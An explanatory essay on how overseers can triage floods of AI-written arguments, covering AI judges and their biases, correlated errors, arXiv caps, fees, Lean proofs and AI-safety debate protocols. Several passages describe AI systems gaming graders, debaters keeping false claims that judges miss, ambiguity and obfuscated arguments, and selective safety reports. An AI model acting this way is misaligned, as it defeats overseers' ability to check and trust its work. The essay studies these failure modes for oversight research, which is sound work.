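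Even a very accurate checker would make a poor filter if one flag were enough to reject an argument. A long argument may contain 40 checkable claims. If the checker wrongly flags 2% of correct claims, about 55% of completely correct arguments of that length will get at least one flag and be rejected (1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55). Flags are more useful for showing a reader which claims to look up.

### Ranking research by merit

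The most direct test of ranking comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which examined whether AI models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. An AI model wrote the proposals, mostly from questions that could have motivated real projects. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

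The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. Guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers, who had not taken part in the same discussion, would agree with the researcher 77% of the time. An overseer who used Fable 5 to keep one proposal from each such pair would therefore discard the researcher's choice about 40% of the time.

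Even the 60% may be partly luck. If all 19 models in the study had guessed on 92 pairs, the best would typically have scored about 60% and the worst about 40%, almost exactly the range of the real scores. There is some evidence that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing, because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it spent more effort on reasoning. More effort also raised its score from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time, which is closer to how arguments reach an overseer. But both results come from the same small set of pairs, and Baig and colleagues found no other model that improved with effort in both set-ups.

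High general ability doesn't seem to make a model good at this kind of judgement. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

When both proposals answered the same question, models tended to choose the one that answered it more directly, although their instructions told them not to focus on this. This accounts for part of the result. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the 18 same-question pairs right. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. An overseer who tells an AI judge what question the arguments should address could run into the same problem. Answering a question closely is also one of the signs that AI has made easy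 to produce, as the job proposals on Freelancer.com showed.

### How good are the human judges?

The human figure of 77% describes clear cases that people had discussed, so an expert reading quickly and alone would probably do worse. Before discussion, researchers' preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% among judgements made with strong confidence but stayed near chance among the rest. Requiring a two-point gap in scores raised the 68% further.

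In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one commenter objected that the researchers could discuss their judgements while the models could not. One of the test's creators replied that a good reasoning model should benefit more from extra thinking time than from imitating a discussion, but he accepted that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another commenter calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that neither they nor the models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion.

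That is a reasonable criticism of *TASTE* as a measure of research judgement. In *TasteVal* (2026), a comparison of AI systems and human experts on experimental research, the 24 experts spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before they started. But a first sorting is meant to be quick, and an overseer with thousands of arguments cannot have two experts discuss each one for an hour. The realistic human alternative to an AI judge is a hurried reader, and another hurried reader might choose differently.

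The recorded discussions also help show which work an AI system could take over. Baig and colleagues traced 17% of the disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal and 9% to one not knowing about earlier work. An AI assistant could prevent many of these by checking particular points. Looking up an answer would not settle the 23% that came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work in new conditions, or the 21% that came from how much weight each researcher gave to importance, novelty and practicality.

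*TASTE* measures agreement with researchers, so a model that disagrees with them could still be right, and only later results could show whether it was. An overseer should trust an AI ranking more where past rankings can be compared with how the arguments turned out. Few such comparisons exist for broad claims about the safety of future systems.

### What sways an AI judge

AI judges also respond to features unrelated to merit. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, the models' stated preferences moved by up to 25 percentage points. An overseer can cancel the order effect by asking in both orders and averaging the answers, as Baig and colleagues did, but the models whose preferences moved most still scored worse after averaging. A judge whose answer depends on the order probably has no firm preference between the proposals, and averaging cannot correct that.

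*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that AI judges could also favour longer answers, even when the extra text only repeated earlier points. The strongest model tested was much less prone to this than the others, so the bias may have shrunk since. A confident tone may also sway AI judges. An AI writer can easily supply both length and confidence, so a judge that rewards either will soon receive arguments that have it.

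Models may also favour their own work. Zheng and colleagues saw signs of this in some of the models they tested, but had too little data to settle the question. Chae and colleagues found that their judges had no general preference for their own selections when these were unlabelled, but none of those models had written any of the text, so they had no style of their own to recognise.

These biases do most harm when the writer and the judge are similar models. Suppose a draft contains ten errors, and the writer detects and corrects seven of them before sending it. A second copy of the same model, acting as judge, will probably miss the other three, because they are the kind of error this model fails to detect. A different judge that also detects 70% of errors, but whose misses are unrelated to the writer's, would find about two of the three. Both judges would do equally well on a test with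 randomly inserted errors.

An AI writer similar to the judge may also be good at predicting what the judge will reward. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives his impression, not a measurement, that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. One would expect this if developers train models partly on other models' verdicts. People can also write text specifically to mislead AI reviewers, and Boos reports such text in manuscripts from at least 14 institutions in eight countries.

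### Trials in real peer review

Conferences have begun to use AI systems in their review process, mostly in supporting roles. In a large randomised trial at ICLR 2025, an AI system checked submitted reviews for vague or unprofessional comments and emailed suggestions to the reviewers. When one reviewer wrote that a paper might not suit the conference, the system suggested saying which aspects of the work did not fit. Reviewers could ignore the advice.

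Chen and colleagues report that the trial covered more than 20,000 reviews, of which 43% received suggestions, and reviewers revised about a quarter. The revised reviews were clearer and more informative, and authors and reviewers engaged with each other more. Chen and colleagues also surveyed and interviewed reviewers, who welcomed help with clarity but doubted that the system could add much on substance, and resisted suggestions that touched on their own judgement of the paper. The trial is good evidence that AI can improve the wording of reviews at scale. It did not test whether AI can tell a sound paper from an unsound one, because the system never judged the papers.

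A pilot at AAAI-26, a large general AI conference, went further and made AI-written reviews part of the official process. Wang and colleagues cite it as evidence that automated review can run at scale. They also caution that a review can be helpful, or read like a human one, even when its judgement is unreliable. Triage depends on reliable judgement, because helpful comments make no difference if the overseer never reads the argument.

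Scores from AI reviews are a weaker guide than their comments. Boos reports that *The AI Review Lottery* found that AI-assisted reviews raised papers' scores and acceptance rates. In Emi's data on ICLR 2026, reviews with more AI involvement also gave higher scores. If a paper has four reviewers and AI-assisted reviews score one point higher than others, one such review raises the paper's average score by a quarter of a point. That could decide a borderline case for reasons unrelated to the paper.

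Boos cites an analysis of 11,000 AI-written reviews of 1,000 machine-learning papers, in which the ratings were more positive than human ratings, varied less and were overconfident. An overseer who used the same AI judge for every argument could correct for the generosity by raising the pass mark. The lack of variation is harder to correct, because if a judge gives nearly every argument the same score, incidental differences in wording will decide which ones rank highest.

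The test in medicine that came closest to sorting by merit had poor results. Shen and colleagues asked five openly available models to place 200 manuscripts on transplantation in one of four bands, according to the quality of the journal. Boos reports that the best set-up chose the right band 35% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. These models were weaker than the best available in 2026, and a journal's standing is an imperfect measure of a paper's soundness. But a journal that wanted to keep manuscripts on its own computers, as Boos recommends for confidentiality, would have to use an openly available model.

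### Ten copies are not ten opinions

An overseer could compensate for an unreliable judge by using many judges and taking a majority vote. This works very well if the judges' mistakes are independent. Suppose nine AI judges each pass 80% of sound arguments and 5% of unsound ones, like the filter in the running example, and an argument passes if at least five approve it. If their mistakes are independent, the vote would pass 98 of the 100 sound arguments and almost none of the 9,900 unsound ones.

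Real AI judges share many of their errors, with an average correlation of 0.21 among the ten that Hossain and colleagues tested. A simple way to represent this is to suppose that a few arguments have some feature that misleads every judge at once, while all other mistakes are separate. If *e* is a judge's error rate, *r* the correlation between two judges' errors and *c* the share of arguments that mislead everyone, then

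*r* = *c*(1 − *e*) / (*e*(1 − *c*)).

At a correlation of 0.21, about 5% of sound arguments (where *e* is 20%) and about 1.1% of unsound arguments (where *e* is 5%) mislead every judge. The table also includes a correlation of 0.8, chosen to represent copies of one model.

| | Sound passed (of 100) | Unsound passed (of 9,900) | Share of passed that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 80 | 495 | 14% |
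| Nine judges, separate errors | 98 | fewer than 1 | over 99% |
| Nine judges, correlation 0.21 | 94 | 108 | 47% |
| Nine judges, correlation 0.8 | 83 | 400 | 17% |

Nine varied judges still do much better than one, more than tripling the share of sound arguments among those that pass, but nine near-copies barely help. Adding more judges would not help either, since even a thousand would all make the mistakes that the nine share. Real judges also share some errors with only part of the group, which would change the exact figures.

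Senders can make the correlation worse. The calculation assumes that misleading arguments turn up by chance, but a sender with access to the same models can test drafts on them and send only those that pass. Every argument that reaches the overseer may then contain something that misleads the whole group.

Shared errors also weaken rules that look cautious. Boos proposes a system in which three AI models score each manuscript from 1 to 5 on four criteria. If a paper's authors agree in advance, the models can reject it when at least two of the three score it below 3.5 on the same criterion. Boos chose this rule so that one model's mistake could not cause a rejection. Suppose each model has a 10% chance of wrongly giving a sound paper such a low score on any one criterion. If all these mistakes were independent, the rule would reject about 11% of sound papers. If the three models always made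 the same mistakes, it would reject 34%, the same as one model acting alone.

Unanimous approval from several AI judges is most informative when the judges come from different developers and see different evidence. One might check the calculations while another compares the conclusions with earlier results. A human reader adds more variety, even if they are no more accurate than the models, as long as they do not see the models' verdicts first. In Boos's design, human reviewers know that a paper passed the AI stage but never see its scores, so the scores cannot influence their judgement.

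### Which tasks to hand over

The evidence supports using AI judges to check arguments. They can look up every reference and recalculate every figure in 10,000 arguments, which no human team would do, and a person can then confirm the important problems they flag. If an argument is a formal proof, a program can check it, as the next section explains.

How useful an AI judge's ranking is depends on the kind of argument. An overseer who can compare the judge's past rankings with later results can measure how well it ranks and decide how much to rely on it. Where no such results exist, tests so far give little reason to think that a model's ranking of research is much better than a random order. An overseer can still use the ranking as weak evidence, alongside other signs such as the source's record on similar questions.

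But ranking can become rejection even if nobody intends it to. If the overseer has time to read 200 arguments, the one the AI judge ranks 201st goes unread. Supporters of AI sorting can fairly reply that most of the 10,000 arguments would go unread anyway, so AI sorting should be compared with another quick method, not with a careful human reading of everything. Even so, a random draw has one advantage over an AI judge that ranks no better than chance, because it gives an unusual argument a new chance each time somebody sends it, while the same judge may rank it near the bottom every time.

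The evidence does not support letting an AI judge reject arguments based on its overall impression. The ICLR trial left every decision to people, and under Boos's default rule the models can send a paper back for revision but cannot make the final decision to reject it. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, says that editors should not use generative AI to produce publication decisions.

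Testing could justify giving an AI judge more responsibility. If the judge accepted all of 100 varied arguments that the overseer knew to be sound, the overseer could be 95% confident that it rejects fewer than about 3% of arguments like those. Senders will adapt, so the overseer would need to repeat the test with new examples. The test should also include unusual sound arguments, because the judge is most likely to reject these and others might not think of them.

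Rejections based on a specific fault are a partial exception. If an AI judge rejects an argument on the grounds that its third step does not follow from the second, a person can often check that claim in a few minutes, even if reading the whole argument would take hours. An overseer could let such rejections stand and check a random sample to estimate how often the alleged faults are real, which is much easier to establish than whether an argument was worth reading.

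## Can senders be made to bear the cost of checking?

AI judges can take over some of the overseer's work, but sending an argument still costs almost nothing. An overseer can also shift some of the burden to senders by asking for something that AI has not made free or that makes the argument quicker to check. The main options are a cap on submissions, a fee or refundable deposit, a test of whether the sender understands the argument, and evidence that a machine can check. Caps, fees and tests work like the costly signals described earlier, because they are less of a burden for senders with good arguments.

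### Caps on submissions

On 1 October 2026 arXiv, the largest preprint repository, limited each person to two submissions per calendar month. Boboris (2026) explains why in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Papers used to take so long to write that few people could submit many, and moderators dealt individually with those who did. Monthly submissions then nearly doubled, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when arXiv also received almost 9,000 support tickets. Submissions in the AI category rose more than sixfold over the same two years (闻乐, 2026).

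The moderators are volunteers who check that papers meet basic scholarly standards. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, saying that a fairly small share of authors send many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. This can delay other people's papers by days or weeks. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

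Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4.4% more than in September, but one month can't show that the cap failed, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. At the average growth rate of the previous two years, submissions would have risen by about 3% in a month, and October has set records in earlier years too.

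The total is also a poor measure of a rule aimed at a few prolific senders. If 1,000 people had each planned to send five papers in October but sent two because of the cap, it would have kept out 3,000 papers, about 7% of the total, and a seasonal rise could hide much of that drop. Moderators' review times and rejection rates before and after the change would be more informative.

The cap has a loophole because, according to theHigherGeometer's (2026) summary of the rules, it counts only the papers a person submits, not those their co-authors submit. telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns, and even five co-authors have ten submissions a month between them. Counting each paper against all its authors would close the loophole, but a student's paper could then be refused because a senior co-author had already reached the limit.

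Rejected papers count towards the cap, so sending a weak paper uses up a place that could have gone to a better one. The cap helps more when senders can tell which of their arguments are good. Suppose someone has 20 arguments, one of them sound, and may send two. If they can pick out the two most promising, they will include the sound one, and the base rate among the arguments they send rises from 5% to 50%. If they pick two at random, the base rate stays at 5% on average, and there is a 90% chance that they leave out the sound one. Someone who has generated 20 arguments without reading them would be picking at random, so the cap gives them a reason to do some checking first.

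A cap delays senders who have a lot of good work. At two papers a month, one person would need 30 years to post the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. A cap also needs reliable identities. Gault reports that since January 2026, arXiv has required new authors to get an endorsement from an existing author. This makes extra names harder to obtain. An overseer of AI systems would have to apply the cap to each operator rather than each name, as with track records.

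### Why cheaper research could mean less knowledge

Fees let people send as much as they are willing to pay for. Achim makes the most detailed case for them, using a model of what an editor can learn from the papers authors choose to write.

Authors in the model know how good their research is, but the editor doesn't. The editor sees only a paper's scope (how ambitious and extensive it is) and decides how deeply to review papers of each scope. Authors want reviewers to confirm that their work has value, but producing a paper of greater scope takes more effort, so scope can be a costly signal of quality.

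The figures in this example are invented. Each is what a paper and its review are worth to the author, before subtracting the cost of writing.

| | Strong author | Weak author |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious paper | 10 | 6 |
| Modest paper | 3 | 2 |
| Gain from choosing the ambitious paper | 7 | 4 |

If an ambitious paper costs 5 more to produce than a modest one, the strong author writes one and the weak author does not. If AI lowers the extra cost to 2.5, both write ambitious papers, and scope no longer distinguishes them. In general, the weak author stays with the modest paper only while

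*v*(ambitious) − *v*(modest) ≤ *c*(ambitious) − *c*(modest),

where *v* is the value of each paper to the weak author and *c* is the cost of producing it. As production gets cheaper, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero.

The editor can demand still more scope from strong authors, but reviewers then have more to read. Achim proves that preserving the difference in value between the two kinds of paper would eventually take more reviewer time than any fixed budget allows. The editor can instead make imitation less rewarding by giving ambitious papers less scrutiny than they merit and modest ones more. Either way, reviewers establish less knowledge per hour than they could.

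Reviewers then offer fewer hours, which reduces verified knowledge further. Achim's main result is that, beyond some level of technology, easier production can lower verified knowledge and reviewing time but never raise them, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. The decline may end once the editor stops trying to tell the authors apart. If the editor could observe quality directly, easier production would never reduce verified knowledge or reviewing time.

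This is a mathematical result, and Achim does not estimate where the threshold lies or whether any field has passed it. Achim also assumes that AI makes papers easier to write but not easier to check. In the model, faster checking or better information about quality before review would raise the amount of verified knowledge. Society could still gain overall even if verified knowledge fell, because research would take fewer resources to produce.

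### Fees and deposits

A fee can replace the cost that AI has removed. With two types of author, the extra charge for an ambitious paper has to satisfy

Δ<sub>weak</sub> ≤ *s*(ambitious) − *s*(modest) ≤ Δ<sub>strong</sub>,

where *s* is the fee for each kind of paper and Δ is what each author gains from choosing the ambitious one, after production costs. Once AI has lowered the extra cost to 2.5 in the example, the weak author gains 1.5 and the strong author 4.5. An extra charge of 3 therefore puts off the weak author but not the strong one. In Achim's two-type illustration, fees of this kind give the same result as an editor who can see quality directly, once production is cheap enough.

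The fee has to rise with the paper's scope. If the editor charges 3 for every paper, the weak author still gains 1.5 by choosing the ambitious paper. Submission fees at real journals are mostly flat. Achim cites a census of 500 economics journals in which 22.6% charged for submission, with a median fee of $143.

A flat fee affects whether people submit at all, which may be enough for an overseer facing thousands of arguments. If acceptance is worth $1,000 to a sender, a $100 fee makes it unprofitable to submit an argument with less than a 10% chance of acceptance. A $100 deposit, returned if the argument is accepted, deters senders with less than about a 9% chance. The deposit is much cheaper for people with good arguments, because someone with a 90% chance of acceptance expects to lose $10 instead of $100. But a sender with a sound argument still loses the deposit if reviewers wrongly reject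 it, and an overseer who keeps forfeited deposits has a reason to find fault.

The main objection to a fee is that some people with good arguments can't pay it. A fee of $143 is trivial for a company but a serious expense for many students and for researchers in poorer countries. Waivers would help, but somebody has to decide who qualifies, and someone using many names could apply for a waiver under each one.

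Fees also fail to deter the senders with the most to gain. Suppose acceptance is worth $10,000 to a company and $500 to an independent researcher. With a $100 fee, the company will send an argument with a 2% chance of acceptance, while the researcher won't send one with a 15% chance. A company seeking approval for a new AI system could gain far more than $10,000, so no ordinary fee would stop it from sending weak arguments that the system is safe. A critic who thinks the system is dangerous may gain nothing from being right, so a fee could easily deter them from sending their argument.

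The free data-transfer program curl used to pay people who reported real security flaws. In 2025, AI-written reports of imaginary flaws were taking up much of its volunteers' time, and fewer than one report in 20 described a real vulnerability. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, considered charging a refundable fee but thought it would be hostile for a project that wanted to be open to everyone. He ended the payments in January 2026 instead. Removing a reward discourages weak reports much as a fee would, without charging anyone, but it also gives skilled people less reason to look for flaws.

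Achim also considers letting authors buy reviewers' time at a market price. Authors would then bear the full cost of checking their work, and cheaper production would never reduce the total benefit to authors and reviewers. But he points out that paying reviewers by the hour or by the report does not reward them for being careful.

### What could an AI system pay with?

An AI debater has no money, but its developer can penalize it during training by lowering its reward when a claim turns out to be false. Suppose a debater receives a reward of 1 for winning, and a false claim would raise its chance of winning by 10 percentage points, for an expected gain of 0.1. If the judge checks one claim in four and each failed claim lowers the reward by 0.5, the expected penalty is 0.125, so training should discourage the claim. The objection about poverty doesn't apply here, since the developer can set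 the same penalties for every debater.

The penalty's effect depends on how accurate the judge's checks are. If the judge detects half of the false claims it checks, the expected penalty falls to about 0.06 and the debater gains by making the false claim. If the judge also wrongly fails a fifth of the true claims it checks, a true claim carries an expected penalty of 0.025, and training will discourage true claims that add less than that to the chance of winning. The debater would learn to leave out true claims that judges tend to reject and keep false ones that they miss. Bowkis and colleagues described the same problem with training on human approval.

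An overseer could also put a sender's future attention at stake by giving each system a fixed amount of reading time and deducting some whenever one of its arguments fails. The deduction will change how a system argues only if its training rewards success over many arguments, or if its operator responds by sending better arguments. Even without such a change, the overseer will spend less time on sources whose arguments have failed before.

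arXiv already imposes a penalty of this kind. Authors who submit unchecked AI output risk a year's suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026), if there is "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist. Under the monthly cap, a year's suspension costs an author up to 24 submissions. Even if moderators catch only 5% of careless papers, each one costs its author an expected 1.2 submissions, more than the place it used up. The threat means little to someone who has no plans to submit again or who can return under another name. Research integrity experts in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) supported the suspension but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

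### Tests of understanding

Senders can also be required to spend time showing that they have thought about what they are sending. In an online discussion about the growing number of AI-written forum posts, one contributor proposed that if a detection program classed a post as AI-generated, its author should have to answer an AI system's detailed questions about it before it could appear. The quiz would test whether a person had engaged with the idea in detail, which the contributor considered the useful thing to know about such a post.

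Another participant asked what would stop authors from using AI to answer the questions. The contributor accepted that a determined cheat would be hard to stop, but guessed that most people who post poor AI text mean well and would follow a clear instruction not to use AI. Holding the quiz by voice would make cheating harder, but it would also be more expensive and annoying. Nobody in the exchange had tried any of these measures.

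A quiz restores some of the old limit on volume. If each takes 15 minutes, a person can complete at most 32 in an eight-hour day, however many posts an AI system has written for them. A quiz is less useful for testing whether an argument is sound, because people can understand an argument thoroughly and still be wrong. It would be most effective at removing arguments that even the sender has not read.

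Quizzing the AI system that wrote the argument would achieve much less, because the system can produce fluent answers as easily as it produced the text. An overseer can instead quiz the people responsible for the system. If a team submits an AI-written case that its new model is safe, the overseer can ask a team member, in person, which test result the conclusion depends on most and what would follow if that result were wrong. A team that can't answer has not checked the argument itself, and the overseer can send the case back without reading further.

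### Evidence a machine can check

The best thing to ask senders for is evidence that makes the argument easier to check, since a fee or a quiz uses up their resources without helping the overseer check it. This approach has gone furthest in mathematics. OpenAI published ten results in August 2026, and thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's estimate that finding them took about $2,000 of computing at its own prices, or $200 each. The model that found the results then rewrote each argument in Lean, the proof-checking program described in the first section. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* adds that its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean proofs, and that the company takes responsibility for their correctness.

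The October release was much larger, with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported that about 45% of them (roughly 325) came with proof code, which leaves almost 400 for people to check by reading. Retraction Watch, which tracks withdrawn papers, reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Those three, 0.4% of the release, are a minimum count of the flawed manuscripts, because nobody could have read 400 research papers in a day.

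OpenAI had also sorted the results extensively before anyone outside saw them. Mowshowitz reported that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, so it released nothing for roughly nine in ten of them. Unlike an anonymous sender, who could have posted every failed attempt, a company with a reputation to protect has a reason to hold them back.

Lean works by passing every step of a proof to a small program, its kernel, which accepts the step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A proof that depends on a sign error will not pass. It makes no difference who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds, so readers no longer have to trust the author, only the checker. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists three things that the kernel doesn't settle:

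- The author may have added an axiom, which is a statement that Lean accepts without proof.
- The author may have left a gap, using a command that tells Lean to treat an unproved step as proved.
- The statement that Lean checked may not be the one that the paper claims to prove.

Software can find added axioms and gaps in seconds. A person has to compare the statements, and mistakes there are easy to miss because Lean reports no error. Suppose an author means to prove something about every whole number above 5, but the formal version mistakenly covers only numbers that are both above 5 and below 3. No such numbers exist, so the statement is true whatever it says about them, and Lean will accept a proof of a few lines. Real mismatches are usually hidden in definitions, so a specialist had to check the 218 new definitions in the August release.

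A proof checker also doesn't show whether a result matters. Of thousands of correct theorems, only a few may interest anyone, and an expert still has to pick them out. Achim expects automated checks to shift experts' work from finding errors to deciding what is new and important.

Even so, formal proofs can save an overseer a lot of time. Suppose 45 of the 100 sound arguments in the running example come with a valid formal proof, none of the unsound ones do, and comparing a formal statement with the claim takes a tenth as long as a full reading. An overseer with time for 200 readings can confirm those 45 arguments in the time of about five readings. The overseer could spend the other 195 readings on arguments that pass the quick filter and find about 16 more sound ones, for a total of 61, compared with 28 when nobody supplies proofs. Refusing to read anything without a proof would limit the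 total to 45, so it is better to offer a faster check for arguments with proofs than to require proofs.

Most arguments about AI systems can't be checked this way in full. There is no agreed formal definition of deceiving a user, so a sender can't supply a Lean proof that a system will never do it. The sender might prove a theorem about a simplified model of the system, but even if the proof is correct, the model could leave out the behaviour the overseer is worried about. Parts of such an argument can still be checkable. A sender who reports a security flaw can attach a program that triggers it, and one who reports an experiment can supply the code and data so the overseer's computers can repeat the analysis. The overseer then has to judge whether the experiment was a fair test of the claim, which is much less work than finding out whether the reported numbers are real.

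## How does debate decide what the judge has to read?

A proof checker such as Lean can't verify most arguments about AI systems, so somebody has to read them. Debate cuts down the reading by letting an opponent choose which part of an argument the judge sees. The opponent gains from finding a flaw, so it has a reason to search the whole argument and show the judge the worst step.

### One path through an argument

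Irving and colleagues picture everything that anyone could say about a question as a tree. An answer branches into reasons, each reason into objections, and each objection into replies. Justifying the answer may take the whole tree, which is far too large to read. But if both debaters choose their best move at every branch, the judge only has to follow the path they take. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where an amateur can't evaluate a professional's moves but can count the score at the end, and the result of one game is evidence about which player is stronger.

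They also give an example with exact rules. Suppose a debater, Alice, says how many prime numbers there are below a trillion, and her opponent, Bob, says she is wrong. Alice gives separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, and after 40 splits they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up to the one before and that Alice is right about whether the last number is prime.

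A competitive debater loses marks for leaving a point unanswered, but under these rules Bob can ignore 99 good points and attack the hundredth. Irving and colleagues worry that judges will find this unnatural and keep believing an argument because its other points were convincing. The rule also needs adjusting when many weak pieces of evidence add up to a strong case, so that Alice has to state how confident she is in each piece and Bob can attack a weak one only if she has overstated her confidence in it.

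### Cross-examination

In the prime-counting debate, the judge still has to follow 40 rounds. To measure how little a judge could read, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits (yes-or-no values) that a judge must inspect, across the question and the debate transcript, to reach the right verdict whenever the honest side plays well. The measure doesn't count how much the debaters write, which is reasonable when text takes almost no effort to produce.

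Their main technique is cross-examination. It applies to any answer that comes from a long calculation made of small steps, each of which combines two earlier values by a known rule:

1. Alice writes down the value of every step, ending with her answer.
2. Bob either accepts the calculation or gives the number of one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads Bob's number, then Alice's value for that step and the two values it depends on.
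4. Bob wins if Alice's value does not follow from the other two. Otherwise, Alice wins.

If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one of her steps must be wrong, because correct steps from the right inputs lead to the right answer. She can change other values to hide the mistake, but the mismatch then appears at another step. If her answer is right and she has written every value honestly, any step Bob picks will pass.

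The number of bits the judge reads is at most

log₂(number of steps) + 3.

In a calculation of a million steps, Bob needs 20 bits to write the number of the step, since 2²⁰ is about 1.05 million, and the three values take one bit each. The judge therefore reads 23 bits, of which only three concern the argument itself and the other 20 identify the step to check. A billion steps would need only ten more bits.

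No method can reduce the judge's reading much further. If a judge reads *k* bits and chooses each one based on the bits already read, there are at most 2ᵏ positions in the input that the judge could read. So if the answer depends on every one of a million input bits, the judge must read at least 20 bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main theorem covers a much wider class of questions. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can settle, given unlimited time, using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game with a limited number of turns. PSPACE/poly also allows a limited amount of advice, prepared in advance for each length of question. The theorem states that debate can settle exactly the questions in PSPACE/poly when the amount the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of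 the question's length. Irving and colleagues had already proved that debate can settle every question in PSPACE if the judge works through the transcript. In the newer proof, Alice also writes out the judge's reasoning about the transcript, and Bob points to a mistake in it.

The theorem describes perfect players. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues for focusing research on learning instead of drawing the tempting conclusion that a person could supervise AI systems that solve problems in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues offered the theorem as an analogy and did not expect trainable systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

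### Why not check steps at random?

Without an opponent to point out flaws, a judge could check steps at random. If a million-step argument contains one flaw, 100 random checks have a 0.01% chance of finding it, and the judge would have to check 950,000 steps to have a 95% chance. In a debate, an opponent who knows where the flaw is can point to it, so the judge has to check only that step.

Random checks work much better when an argument can be wrong only if it contains many errors. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses this to supervise a single AI system with no opponent. Suppose a conclusion rests on thousands of human judgements and would stay the same if up to 1% of them were wrong. It can be false only if more than 1% are wrong, in which case 300 random checks would find an error about 95% of the time. The AI system must also prove that it combined the judgements correctly,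 which Chen and colleagues handle with techniques from cryptography. They suggest making arguments more robust by rewording a question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) explain in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* why the judge can't always check only part of an argument. If the conclusion depends on every judgement being right, the judge has to check them all. Purely mathematical claims avoid this problem because a proof can be written so that an error anywhere shows up almost everywhere, and reading three randomly chosen bits then gives useful evidence. But they point out that this result doesn't hold when some steps depend on human judgement, because nobody can write out the rules by which a person decides. They instead use competition between two debaters to make checking efficient.

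Cross-examination needs three conditions to achieve this:

- The argument breaks into steps that someone can check separately.
- The honest side has a debater capable of finding the flawed step.
- The judge rules correctly on that step.

A calculation inside a computer can meet all three, but arguments in ordinary language often don't.

### Breaking ordinary arguments into steps

Some practical disputes narrow in the way the theory requires. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice submits a large change to a program. Bob says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces through the function to defend it, and Bob replies that some outside code it relies on does not behave as she says. Alice cites the documentation, and Bob answers that the live system runs a different version.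 The judge now only has to look up the version number and does not need to understand the rest of the change.

This works because each claim is precise. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that in tests with human debaters and judges, dishonest debaters often made ambiguous statements early on and later chose whichever meaning suited them. Its remedy, designed for AI debaters, was an earlier form of cross-examination. The organisers save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't adjust its answers to fit. In the 23-bit example, Alice writes down every value at the start for the same reason.

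An argument can also mislead without containing any false statements. For example, a report could accurately describe 50 safety tests that a system passed and leave out the kind of test it would fail. Bob would have no false statement to point to, so Barnes and Christiano let the debaters dispute whether the statements together support the answer. The judge can then examine that inference, although judging it may require knowing a lot about the subject.

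Some knowledge doesn't come from step-by-step reasoning. An engineer who has seen hundreds of similar designs may be right to feel 90% sure that a new one will fail, yet be unable to write an argument that an outsider could check line by line. Barnes and Christiano think experts are in this position much more often than they are able to write such an argument. AI systems also learn from large numbers of examples, so an honest debater could know the right answer and still lack an argument the judge can follow.

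### When nobody can find the flaw

In the theory of Debate Query Complexity, the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the flaw if there is one. Real debaters have limited computing power, and if Alice and Bob are copies of one model, they will tend to overlook the same errors. The judge will never hear about an error that both miss.

Barnes and Christiano found a more surprising problem, in which Bob knows that Alice is wrong but can't say where. They call this an obfuscated argument, and illustrate it with the factors of a very large number. Computers can quickly show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, but finding the factors of a number hundreds of digits long can be so hard that encryption systems rely on nobody being able to do it.

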